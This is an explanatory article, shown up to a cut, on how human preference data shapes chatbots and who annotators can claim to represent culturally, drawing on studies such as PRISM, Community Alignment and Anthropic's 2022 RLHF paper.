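# Who Speaks for a Culture When AI Preference Data Is Collected

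## How human preferences train a model, and where culture comes in

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers call these judgments preference data and the people who make them annotators. Who the annotator is hardly matters for a question about long division, but it matters a good deal for one about how to turn down an invitation or what to say to a widow. People in different places would give different advice on such questions, and each piece of advice may be right where it is given. Developers and researchers have therefore begun to recruit annotators to judge on behalf of a country, a language or a community. It is unclear whether those recruits can represent everyone else, or what would entitle them to.

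### From a choice to a score

A language model first learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then give it sample answers to imitate, and preference data enter at the next stage, preference tuning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well documented case at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Workers typed any request they liked, saw two replies and clicked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and clicked the more harmful reply. The team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

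Each choice becomes a training record with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, a prompt might ask for a suitable wedding gift for a colleague. Answer A recommends cash in an envelope, and answer B recommends something for the couple's home. If an annotator picks A, she adds one record in which A is preferred to B. Training normally doesn't use her country or her reasons.

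Developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number for how good it is. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns contests between pairs into scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing because only the difference between them matters, so a score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

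For each record, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability for the answer the annotator chose. The training program calculates a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability, then adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to reduce it. If 69 of every 100 annotators choose A, the total penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of exactly 69%, because a wider gap would reduce the penalty on the 69 records by less than it would increase the penalty on the other 31. Solving the formula for the gap on which training settles gives s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators choosing A.

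### One question, two pools

The annotators now come from two invented groups. Members of group X pick the cash answer 90% of the time, and members of group Y pick it 20% of the time. In a pool that is 70% X, the share choosing cash is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the gap is ln(0.69/0.31), about +0.80. In a pool that is 30% X, the share is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the gap is about −0.36. With this second pool, the reward model ranks the household object above the cash, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

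| Share of pool from X | Share choosing A (cash) | Learned gap, s(A) − s(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 70% | 69% | +0.80 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

The ranking flips when X makes up three sevenths of the pool. A recruiter could unknowingly move the pool across that threshold by advertising the job on a different website. This example is simplified, since a reward model rarely gets a hundred verdicts on one pair. It generalises from many thousands of different pairs, so a leaning in the pool can also affect how it scores answers to questions no annotator ever saw.

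*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as identical, with every choice an independent draw from the same distribution. When annotators do differ, their choices may not reveal it. A 69% share could come from the mixture of X and Y above, or from a uniform crowd in which everybody mildly prefers cash. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that choices between pairs cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Some variants of the formula estimate how reliable each annotator is and give erratic ones less weight. This helps with carelessness, but in a pool full of X, a conscientious member of Y can look much like a careless member of X, so the correction would presumably reduce the minority's influence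 further.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing facts "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admission and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the students who needed it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, with hidden context, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Preference tuning is in this sense an election, though nobody decided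 who should get to vote. Weak preferences count as much as strong ones, and, as they note, voters can have reason to misreport what they want.

### From scores to answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from the original model. Many developers have moved to a simpler method, direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the preference records without a separate reward model. It relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the make-up of the pool matters just as much.

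This step can turn a majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the chatbot starts out giving each half the time. If β is the weight of the drift penalty, the best trade-off between score and drift is a chatbot that gives A and B in the ratio e^(gap/β) to 1. At β = 1, the pool that is 70% X produces a chatbot that recommends cash 69% of the time, which fairly reflects the annotators' preferences. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the same pool produces a chatbot that recommends cash more than 99.9% of the time, while the pool that is 30% X produces one that recommends it less than 3% of the time.

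Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted their workers' choices well. From this they inferred that users would prefer the tuned chatbot at a predictable rate, provided those users were "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender, then tuned separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models tuned on liberal, White and female raters scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better, on measures of emotional awareness or toxicity, than models tuned on conservative, Black and male raters respectively. These gaps between real groups are far smaller than the reversal between X and Y. Raters also disagreed within each group. On Krippendorff's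 alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, each group scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. The way disagreement was handled also had a large effect, as keeping every rating cut toxicity by roughly 53% more than taking a majority vote. Recruitment does shift a model, but in this experiment it was one of several factors that did.

Evidence about whole countries is harder to interpret. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared small open models before and after tuning, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Tuning moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia. The shift is hard to attribute to American annotators, because for three of the four chat models the preference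 judgments came from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from people.

### Who the annotators were, and what developers say now

The first developers to publish this kind of work were fairly open about whom they had hired. Bai and colleagues surveyed 28 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks, and 115 general workers. Of the select workers, 68% were White and 71% had an undergraduate or graduate degree. Of the general workers, 82% were White and 64% had such a degree. Most of the data came from workers based in the United States, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform (an online service that pays people for short tasks). At one stage, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data. The team had also tried the platform's international workers and judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. The team generally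 judged workers by how sophisticated and varied their writing was, so ease in English presumably helped.

Other early annotator pools were skewed differently. DeepMind's annotators for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language, and 81% were White. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Chalkidis (2025) reports in *Decoding Alignment* that 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree.

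OpenAssistant was an attempt to do without hired workers. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked messages in 35 languages. Anyone could join, but the volunteers were mostly young men interested in machine learning. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that 89.1% of annotators were male and that the median age was 26. These figures appear to rest on 270 replies, from about one volunteer in fifty, to a survey announced on the project's Discord server, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that active contributors were more likely to respond. A small number of heavy users also supplied much of the dataset.

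Since then disclosure has shrunk. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (two families), Meta and Alibaba, up to August 2025. Detailed accounts of annotators came almost entirely from 2022 and 2023. For GPT-4 and its successors he found nothing further on how annotators were hired or selected. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that it works with "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers, but don't describe who the workers are. Google reported considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it is unclear whether these included preference data. Alibaba's documents had no information about annotators. Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides secrecy, including a shift of attention to reasoning skills and the growing use of models in place of human judges. *High-Value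 Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) likewise describes preference data as often based on the judgments of language models. Earlier annotators may have contributed to the training of those models, and so may still influence new preference data.

Even a full table of annotators' demographics would not show whose values the data records. The technical literature calls annotators' choices "human preferences," but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients often decide which values those choices should reward. Anthropic's 2022 instructions, for example, told workers that a reply can be unhelpful because it is indirect or fills the conversation with unnecessary chatter. Many people would consider some chatter before business ordinary manners. An annotator who thought so but followed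 the instructions would have recorded Anthropic's view instead of their own.

### Liking a custom and knowing it

A click can also record either an annotator's own preference or her report of a norm. She may choose the answer she personally likes, or the one that fits what people around her consider usual or proper, whether or not she likes it. Someone from X may find envelopes of cash vulgar and still know that every guest brings one, so she could reasonably click either answer when asked which is more "helpful". The 90% in the worked example might therefore describe the tastes of X or its customs, and the two can differ. Most people in X may be privately tired of cash gifts, but each gives one because the others expect it.

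*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction. It sorts 5.6 million pieces of training and test data using a scheme that separates culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics (how people interact) and bias. One example of culture as preference comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, in which someone wrote that they hated the vote for Brexit and still could not accept it. An example of culture as dynamics is a shy traveller's request for tips on approaching Americans. The Brexit message is good evidence of how one person in Britain feels, but not of what Britain chose, since the other side won. The traveller is asking what people do, so knowing anyone's feelings would not help.

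### Three grounds for speaking

Suppose a developer wants the wedding advice to be right for community X. An annotator might be entitled to speak for X because they know its norms, because they belong to a fair sample of its members, or because they have a mandate, meaning authority that X itself has given and can withdraw. The developer would select different people depending on which of these grounds it used.

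If the developer wants knowledge, they would look for a wedding planner, or an aunt who has been to forty weddings and remembers who gave what. These people don't strictly need to belong to X. A caterer from Y who works at X's weddings every Saturday may know more than a twenty-year-old bachelor born into X. The developer also doesn't need hundreds of such people, as long as the few they find agree.

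Fair sampling would include the bachelor again. The developer would draw several hundred adults at random from a list of everyone in X, including people who married abroad and people who hate weddings, or would at least match the group to X on traits such as age, gender and region. Hardly any of them need to be well informed. Any claim that the sample represents X rests on how the developer drew it, and the result is a proportion, such as the percentage of people who would rather give cash.

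To get a mandate, the developer would have to approach X through whatever body X recognises, perhaps an elected council, and accept the person that body appoints. She might know little about gifts and be far from typical of X. But unlike the aunt or the sample, she could permit the developer to use X's material, set terms, or refuse, as Māori organisations have sought to do with data in their language.

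The distinction between liking and knowing helps to show which ground for speaking for a culture suits which task. A claim about a whole community's preferences needs a sample, because even a well-informed person can't know them all. A report of a norm needs somebody who knows the norm, and many people in a random sample may not. Neither sampling nor knowledge gives anyone permission to speak for the community. Ticking "Nigeria" on a profile form doesn't give a crowdworker any of these three grounds, since she may never have learned the custom in question, no one drew her at random, and no Nigerian body appointed her.

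The form lists "Nigeria" because it has no way to list culture directly. Recruiters use country, language and ethnicity as stand-ins because people can state them and platforms can filter by them. Sahu and colleagues call language alone "an insufficient proxy for culture". In OpenAssistant, for example, Spanish was one of the two dominant languages because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project, and the label covers both Madrid and Lima. Gift customs may follow religion, region or income more closely than anything on the form. X and Y could have the same nationality, first language and ethnic label, so a recruiter could balance the pool on all three and still not know how much of it was X.

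## Recruiting through a crowdwork platform: the PRISM dataset

A recruiter who can filter people only by country, language and ethnicity can still try to cover as many countries as possible. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried this on Prolific, a crowdwork platform popular with academic researchers. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to fill in a survey about themselves and then talk to chatbots. The dataset holds 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The paper's appendices also record which people the platform could and couldn't supply.

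### What the participants recorded

The task took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Participants first gave their age, education, religion, country of birth and country of residence, among other things, and wrote a few sentences about their values. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something on which people in their community or country disagree. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the top-rated model. The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. These scores record how strongly someone prefers an answer, though one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

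Unlike Anthropic in 2022, Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidance on what makes an answer good, so the ratings are closer to people's own preferences than to reports of a norm. A Mexican participant's ratings are therefore evidence about Mexico only as part of a fair sample of Mexicans. Participants consented only for themselves and could withdraw their data within 14 days. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because they could not give participants any power over the models that companies release.

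Participants also rated how important it was that a model reflect their own values or cultural perspectives. The ratings varied widely and averaged 54 out of 100, compared with 89 for factual accuracy. Many of the people the study recruited for their cultural variety apparently did not much want a chatbot that matched their culture.

### Working with whoever is on the platform

Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity for only two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom. Kirk and colleagues set up 300 places for each, the minimum for such a sample. They ended up with 386 people in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom, because cyberattacks on their website interrupted some participants, who came back after Prolific had refilled their places.

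Even these two samples matched the census only loosely. Prolific matched each trait separately, so a sample could contain the right number of women and the right number of Black people but the wrong number of Black women. When places for a group took too long to fill, as can happen with people over 65, the platform gave them to people outside that group. The US sample ended up with too many White and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues resampled to correct this, which cut the samples to 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK and still left some groups as much as seven percentage points off. They point out that an exact match is impossible because some quotas are fractions of a person, such as 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24. Discarding people also makes a sample more likely to be unrepresentative in politics, income and other traits that nobody matched.

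Prolific offered no census matching anywhere else. Kirk and colleagues looked for fluent English speakers who lived in the country where they were born, to exclude expatriates. Prolific had 100,585 such workers, about seven in ten of them in the US or the UK. All 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa, and there were 32 in Asia, not counting the Middle East.

Kirk and colleagues split recruitment into 33 studies so that the countries with the most workers would not fill every slot. There was one study each for the US and the UK, 30 for other single countries, and one for the whole of Asia. They set quotas to recruit similar numbers of participants from each world region, and balanced men and women where they could. The table compares the number of eligible workers in some of these places with the number recruited.

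| Place | Eligible workers on Prolific | Participants recruited | Recruits as a share of eligible workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 386 | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 33,678 | 341 | 1% |
| South Africa | 6,584 | 88 | 1% |
| Portugal | 3,284 | 7 | 0.2% |
| Mexico | 1,943 | 69 | 4% |
| Chile | 416 | 65 | 16% |
| New Zealand | 389 | 77 | 20% |
| Israel | 272 | 61 | 22% |
| Asia | 32 | 18 | 56% |

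The quotas held Portugal to seven participants and cut the combined US and UK share from about 70% of eligible workers to just under half of participants. But they could not make up for the small number of workers on the platform in some regions. In Asia, the study recruited more than half of all eligible workers, so a second team seeking as many new participants would have had only 14 people to recruit from.

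Most regions were therefore represented mainly by one or two countries. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 came from Israel. Of the 146 born in Latin America and the Caribbean, 132 came from Mexico or Chile. No participant reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, the world's most populous countries apart from the United States. The dataset includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus, although each religion has more than a billion followers. About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a university degree and 59% were native English speakers.

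### Born in one country, living in another

The 75 countries in PRISM's description are countries of birth. Participants lived in only 38 countries, and more than half of the birth countries had no residents in the dataset. Kirk and colleagues had used workers' Prolific profiles to screen for people who had stayed in their country of birth. In their own survey, however, 179 participants (12%) gave different countries of birth and residence, and Kirk and colleagues kept them in the dataset.

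Those 179 account for much of PRISM's geographical range. Sixty participants were born in Asia but only 18 lived there, all of them in Japan or South Korea, so at least 42 had left the continent. None of the nine participants born in India lived there. Africa was the birthplace of 118 participants and the home of 88. All 19 participants born in Nigeria lived elsewhere. By contrast, 630 participants were born in the US or the UK, and 726 lived there.

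PRISM has 19 participants who were born in Nigeria and none who live there. It has no question about when a person moved, so a researcher cannot tell how familiar these 19 are with the country. One might have left Lagos at the age of three and another last year. They may also judge differently from people who stayed.

### Do rankings differ by region?

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test whether people from different places prefer different models. They turned the ratings into contests between pairs of models and counted scores within five points of each other as ties. Their ranking is based on an imaginary person who starts at one model and repeatedly meets a random challenger. The person moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins over the current model. The more time the person spends at a model in the long run, the higher that model ranks.

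Meta's small model llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia than it did overall. Mistral-7b, from the French company Mistral, ranked seven places higher among those born in Africa, and Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among Americans.

These shifts are weak evidence of regional taste. The Asian group had at most 60 people, most of whom lived outside Asia. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole dataset, the rankings were noisy, with support spread fairly evenly over the ten leading models. A smaller group would produce some large shifts even if birthplace made no difference. The seven-place shifts are also the largest these models made in any region, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

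Differences in topic also complicate the comparison. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in those with no set topic, while claude-2 did the reverse. Participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A model could therefore rank higher or lower in a region because of what people there asked about, even if everyone would have judged the same answer alike.

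Kirk and colleagues partly got around this by finding 40 cases in which two or more participants had typed the same message, received exactly the same answer and rated it. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points. For example, three people asked whether God exists and received the single word "yes", which they rated 71, 17 and 17. Inconsistent use of the slider explains little of the gap, because when one participant happened to get identical answers from two models, the scores differed by only about six points on average. But many of the 40 cases were greetings, and one chatbot's reply to "Hello" got scores from 1 to 100. Such cases are good evidence that individuals differ, but it would be odd to attribute a dislike of that reply to anyone's culture.

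### The seat of power

The consequences of choosing one set of raters over another are easier to study within the US and the UK, where the samples are larger. Ideally, Kirk and colleagues would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback and given it to everyone else. That was beyond the scope of their study, so they simulated a panel "in the seat of power" picking one of the 21 existing models for a whole population.

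1. Draw a panel at random from a country's participants. Some panels have 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample. Others have 100 people from a single group: men, White people, or people aged 45 and over.
2. Average the panel's ratings for each model and select the model with the highest average.
3. Impose that model on a population, such as the whole sample or only its non-White members, and calculate how well it suits them. One measure is their average rating of the model. The other is how often they picked it in conversations where it was on offer.
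4. Repeat with many panels of the same kind, and compare the results with those of other kinds of panel.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, because a handful of people can have unusual tastes. Kirk and colleagues compare panels by a strict test called first-order stochastic dominance. One kind of panel dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of satisfaction, and more likely to reach some. By this test, panels of 100 drawn from everyone in the US sample beat panels of 100 men on satisfaction across the whole sample. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off.

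In the US, panels of 100 White people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than panels of 100 people drawn from everyone, probably because White participants were the majority and a panel made up only of them reflected majority taste more clearly. Non-White participants were worse off under the all-White panels, but a developer who checked only the overall average would have concluded that excluding them was an improvement.

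No panel could have picked a model that was most people's favourite. In the US sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half, and the model's share could only have been lower against all 20 other models at once. The UK sample gave similar results.

The simulation compared groups defined by gender, ethnicity and age within two rich, English-speaking countries. It did not test how a model chosen by Chileans would suit South Africans, and could not have done so with much confidence, because PRISM has no census-matched sample of either. Still, it shows the same effect with real ratings that the wedding example showed with invented ones, and that effect should also hold for a cultural group whose tastes differ from the panel's. How much a whole country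 would lose is unknown. The loss could be larger than the one between American men and women, or smaller if two countries' Prolific workers have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

The simulation probably understates some losses. It counted satisfaction only among Prolific workers, so people who would never join a crowdwork platform were missing from both the panels and the population. The panels could choose only among models that companies had already tuned, and the later Community Alignment paper found the candidate answers in PRISM too alike. Kirk and colleagues add that their samples are too small to be representative on traits they didn't measure, and that they can't separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

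### Who else is missing from the pool

A country's presence on a platform does not mean that all kinds of people there can take part. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025 and found that most still relied on settings in the Global North. They blame the platforms and researchers' own requirements, and reject the common excuse that people elsewhere are "hard to reach". One such requirement is a computer, but they report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and that most annotation tasks don't work on one. PRISM's consent form stated that participants needed a laptop or desktop. Its South African participants were therefore people who were fluent in English, had registered with a British-priced research platform and had a computer, and a gender quota does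 not correct for this selection.

Education also skews the pool, though not in the same way for every language. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers on Prolific to test how well chatbots correct false beliefs. Each participant rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a chatbot's response. English and German speakers reliably changed their minds in the right direction only when the chatbot said outright that the statement was wrong. Chinese speakers did so only when it first affirmed the statement and then hinted at a problem.

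Chinese norms of politeness might explain this, but so might education, since the Chinese speakers reported more of it than the other two groups. With four versions of the response and three languages, each combination also had only about 25 people on average. The researchers had tried to balance education across languages but found too few Chinese speakers on the platform to do it. Differences between national pools on Prolific can thus come from who signs up in each country, which is a serious problem for any study that treats such pools as samples of cultures.

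The same researchers warn that many Prolific workers are experienced at evaluating AI and creating data for it, and have a financial reason to be attentive where an ordinary user might skim. Munir and colleagues describe a related problem in the Global South, where workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. If the client is an American company, an annotator recruited for her local perspective may guess at an American one instead. PRISM reduced this pressure by having no right answers, though participants still knew they were working for researchers at Oxford.

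### Checking where a worker is and who is answering

The 12% of PRISM participants whose countries of birth and residence didn't match help show how far a recruiter can trust a platform's filters, though the figure doesn't show how common deception was. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some Prolific profiles were out of date or incorrect, and nothing in their account points to fraud. But they discovered the mismatch only because participants answered honestly when asked again. Someone who had invented a country to qualify for better-paid work would presumably have given the same false answer both times and passed, as would someone who had rented an account and copied its owner's details.

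Deception of this kind would harm small national samples most. If five people in the US sample were really elsewhere, the results would barely change, but five impostors among the 18 participants in Asia would make up more than a quarter of that continent's sample. A platform could check identity documents when a worker joins, but that would not show who is using the account months later.

Workers may also hand the task to a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to, appealing to their honesty and to the needs of the research, and warned that those who did would not be paid. They used no technical means to prevent it. Afterwards, one of them read 100 randomly chosen pieces of participants' writing and judged that none came from a model. They ran the 46 longest through a commercial detector, which gave about three quarters of them a probability of 1% or less of being machine-written.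 A second author read the other 11 and also found nothing suspicious. The detector had given one of these, a piece of feedback about recipes and food traditions, an 88% probability of being machine-written, but both readers thought it plainly human.

This check is only partly reassuring. Finding no cases in a random sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, assuming a careful reader can recognise AI writing. The check also covered only prose, whereas the preference data consist of slider positions, and a score of 72 does not show whether a person or an AI chose it. PRISM collected its data in late 2023, before AI agents that can use web pages unaided became common, so a study on the same platform today could not rely on the same result.

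Some newer safeguards test attention instead. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, participants had to list three search terms they would use from the chatbot's response. This let the researchers filter out anyone who hadn't engaged with the response, but a chatbot would easily pass the same check.

### Reward models for seven countries

Despite these limits, researchers have begun to use PRISM to build models of national preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It left out the US and the UK because it treated their views as majority opinion, and it left out other countries with too few participants. The cut-off was 20, so Nigeria would have fallen two people short even if everyone born there had counted. Munir and colleagues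 cite an analysis in which 42% of experiments similarly dropped minorities by removing categories with few members.

Oh and colleagues began with two existing reward models trained on general preference data, an older one from the OpenAssistant project and the newer Tülu 3. They trained each model further on ratings from participants in one country, then tested it on other participants from that country. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranked the two answers in the same order as the participant, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages over the seven countries.

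| Starting reward model | No country data | Ordinary training on country data | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Country data helped the older model noticeably. The gain was greatest for Mexico, where accuracy rose from 51.6%, barely better than guessing, to 60.9% with ordinary training and 67.7% with one version of the new method. But ordinary training on South African ratings made the model slightly worse at predicting South Africans' ratings. On average, the country data made almost no difference for Tülu 3. Before seeing any of these ratings, it already predicted them about as well as the older model did after training on them.

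Most of what PRISM's participants liked may not have been specific to their country, so a better general model captures it. Alternatively, the national samples may be too small and noisy for a model to learn what is specific to each country. The tests can't easily distinguish these explanations because Oh and colleagues set aside only 15% of participants for testing, which comes to seven to 14 people per country.

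Their method involves a judgment about which of a country's preferences to trust. It first uses the general reward model to find pairs on which a country's participants disagree with it, and in its full version it discards most of the rest as generic. It then gives each remaining pair a weight

W = e^((s(chosen) − s(rejected)) / β)

where s is the general model's score and β is a setting close to 1. The weight can't exceed 1. If a Chilean participant chose an answer that the general model scored one point below the alternative, her choice counts for e^−1, or about 37% of a full one, at β = 1. If the general model scored it three points below, her choice counts for 5%. The more sharply she departs from the general model, the less she influences the Chilean one.

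Oh and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view, while a small one may reflect a subtle cultural difference. Some caution was necessary, because when they trained the older model on the disagreements alone, without weights, its accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. But a practice that most Chileans accept and most outsiders reject would also look like a large disagreement, and the formula would treat it the same way as a mistake. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their "true country-specific" preferences are only those that conflict with a general reward model, and that finding authentic cultural values would take ethnographic work.

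They also warn that national averages can hide the views of minorities and encourage the idea that a nation has one essential culture. This is a risk with PRISM, which includes only about 65 people from Chile. Mapuche people, the country's largest indigenous group, might not appear among them, and PRISM's ethnicity categories would record any who did only as indigenous. The training data are also all in English, so Oh and colleagues caution that their models may not predict what people prefer in Spanish in Chile and Mexico or in Hebrew in Israel, the languages in which most people there would ask for advice.

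## Matching a country's population: the Community Alignment dataset

PRISM had no participants living in India or Brazil, and only about 1% of its comparisons were in a language other than English. Meta has since paid people in India, Brazil, the United States, France and Italy to judge answers in five languages. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for a survey. A separate group of 3,603 annotators, supplied by a data-labelling platform, produced Community Alignment, the preference dataset Meta released. Zhang and colleagues call the survey samples nationally representative but warn readers not to treat the dataset that way.

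| | Survey | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 (3,000 per country) | 3,603 (505 to 1,192 per country) |
| Population to match | The country's adults | The country's users of generative AI |
| Traits matched | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 people |
| Task | 20 fixed prompts each | Fixed prompts and the annotator's own, typically 26 conversations |

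### What the survey asked

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as how to change a flat tyre or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each respondent saw 20 of them and picked a favourite from four answers to each, all generated by Llama 3.3. One answer was the model's ordinary reply, the "default". For the other three, the researchers asked Llama for answers reflecting different perspectives on some dimension of values, then chose by hand one from each end of the dimension and one in between. Professional translators put the English text into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

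About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, acceptance of social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). For a question about how to budget, the survival answer was to build an emergency fund by cutting non-essential spending, and the self-expression answer was to find money for one's passions.

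A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A respondent's position on each dimension was the average score of the answers she chose. In all five countries, positions varied widely around the middle, and the distributions looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the everyday prompts explain the similarity, since Inglehart and Welzel had worked from questions about God, abortion and national pride. A person's views on those subjects may have little to do with how she wants an everyday question answered.

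Answers to more pointed questions do differ by country. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 500 people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, to predict which of five countries each person came from. It was right 89% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The countries were India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a more varied set than Meta's, but the contrast is still large. How different two cultures look depends heavily on what researchers ask.

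Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and had GPT-4o judge which way each reply leaned. In English, nearly all the models leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. They leaned the same way, a little less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. To compare models with people, the researchers found the lowest score of any model on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Only 41% did, and the other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model was in English.

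### How much of the variety is noise?

That 41% leaves out every time someone picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues dropped these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so keeping it would have given one side two of the four options. But dropping them leaves very little information about each person. A respondent saw about 14 prompts on the two main dimensions, so at these rates a typical American had five or six choices left, or about three per dimension.

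An average of only three choices is noisy. Someone picking at random among the three remaining answers would land in the top or bottom sixth of the scale 30% of the time, so a country where everyone answered at random would also show a wide spread around the middle. If the lowest model scores are at about the midpoint, 17 in 27 random responders would reach them on one dimension, and (17/27)², or about 40%, would reach them on both, which is almost exactly the published figure.

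Respondents were not clicking at random, because random clicking would have selected the default only 25% of the time. Still, the spread must overstate how much people's values differ, by an unknown amount, and 41% is not the share of people whom the models suit. A better test would split each person's choices in two and check whether the halves agree. Community Alignment is more suitable for that because its median annotator made 67 comparisons.

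The discarded choices also contain the survey's largest difference between countries, a 26-point gap between Americans and Indians. The gap could reflect different values, but the default was often just the most useful answer. When the prompt asked for a summary of the 2023 Women's World Cup, only the default said who had won, so anyone who wanted to know had reason to choose it, whatever they thought about the role of women. The Indian figure is also the closest to 25%, so hurried clicking or awkward translation might explain some of the gap.

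### When nobody offers the answer you want

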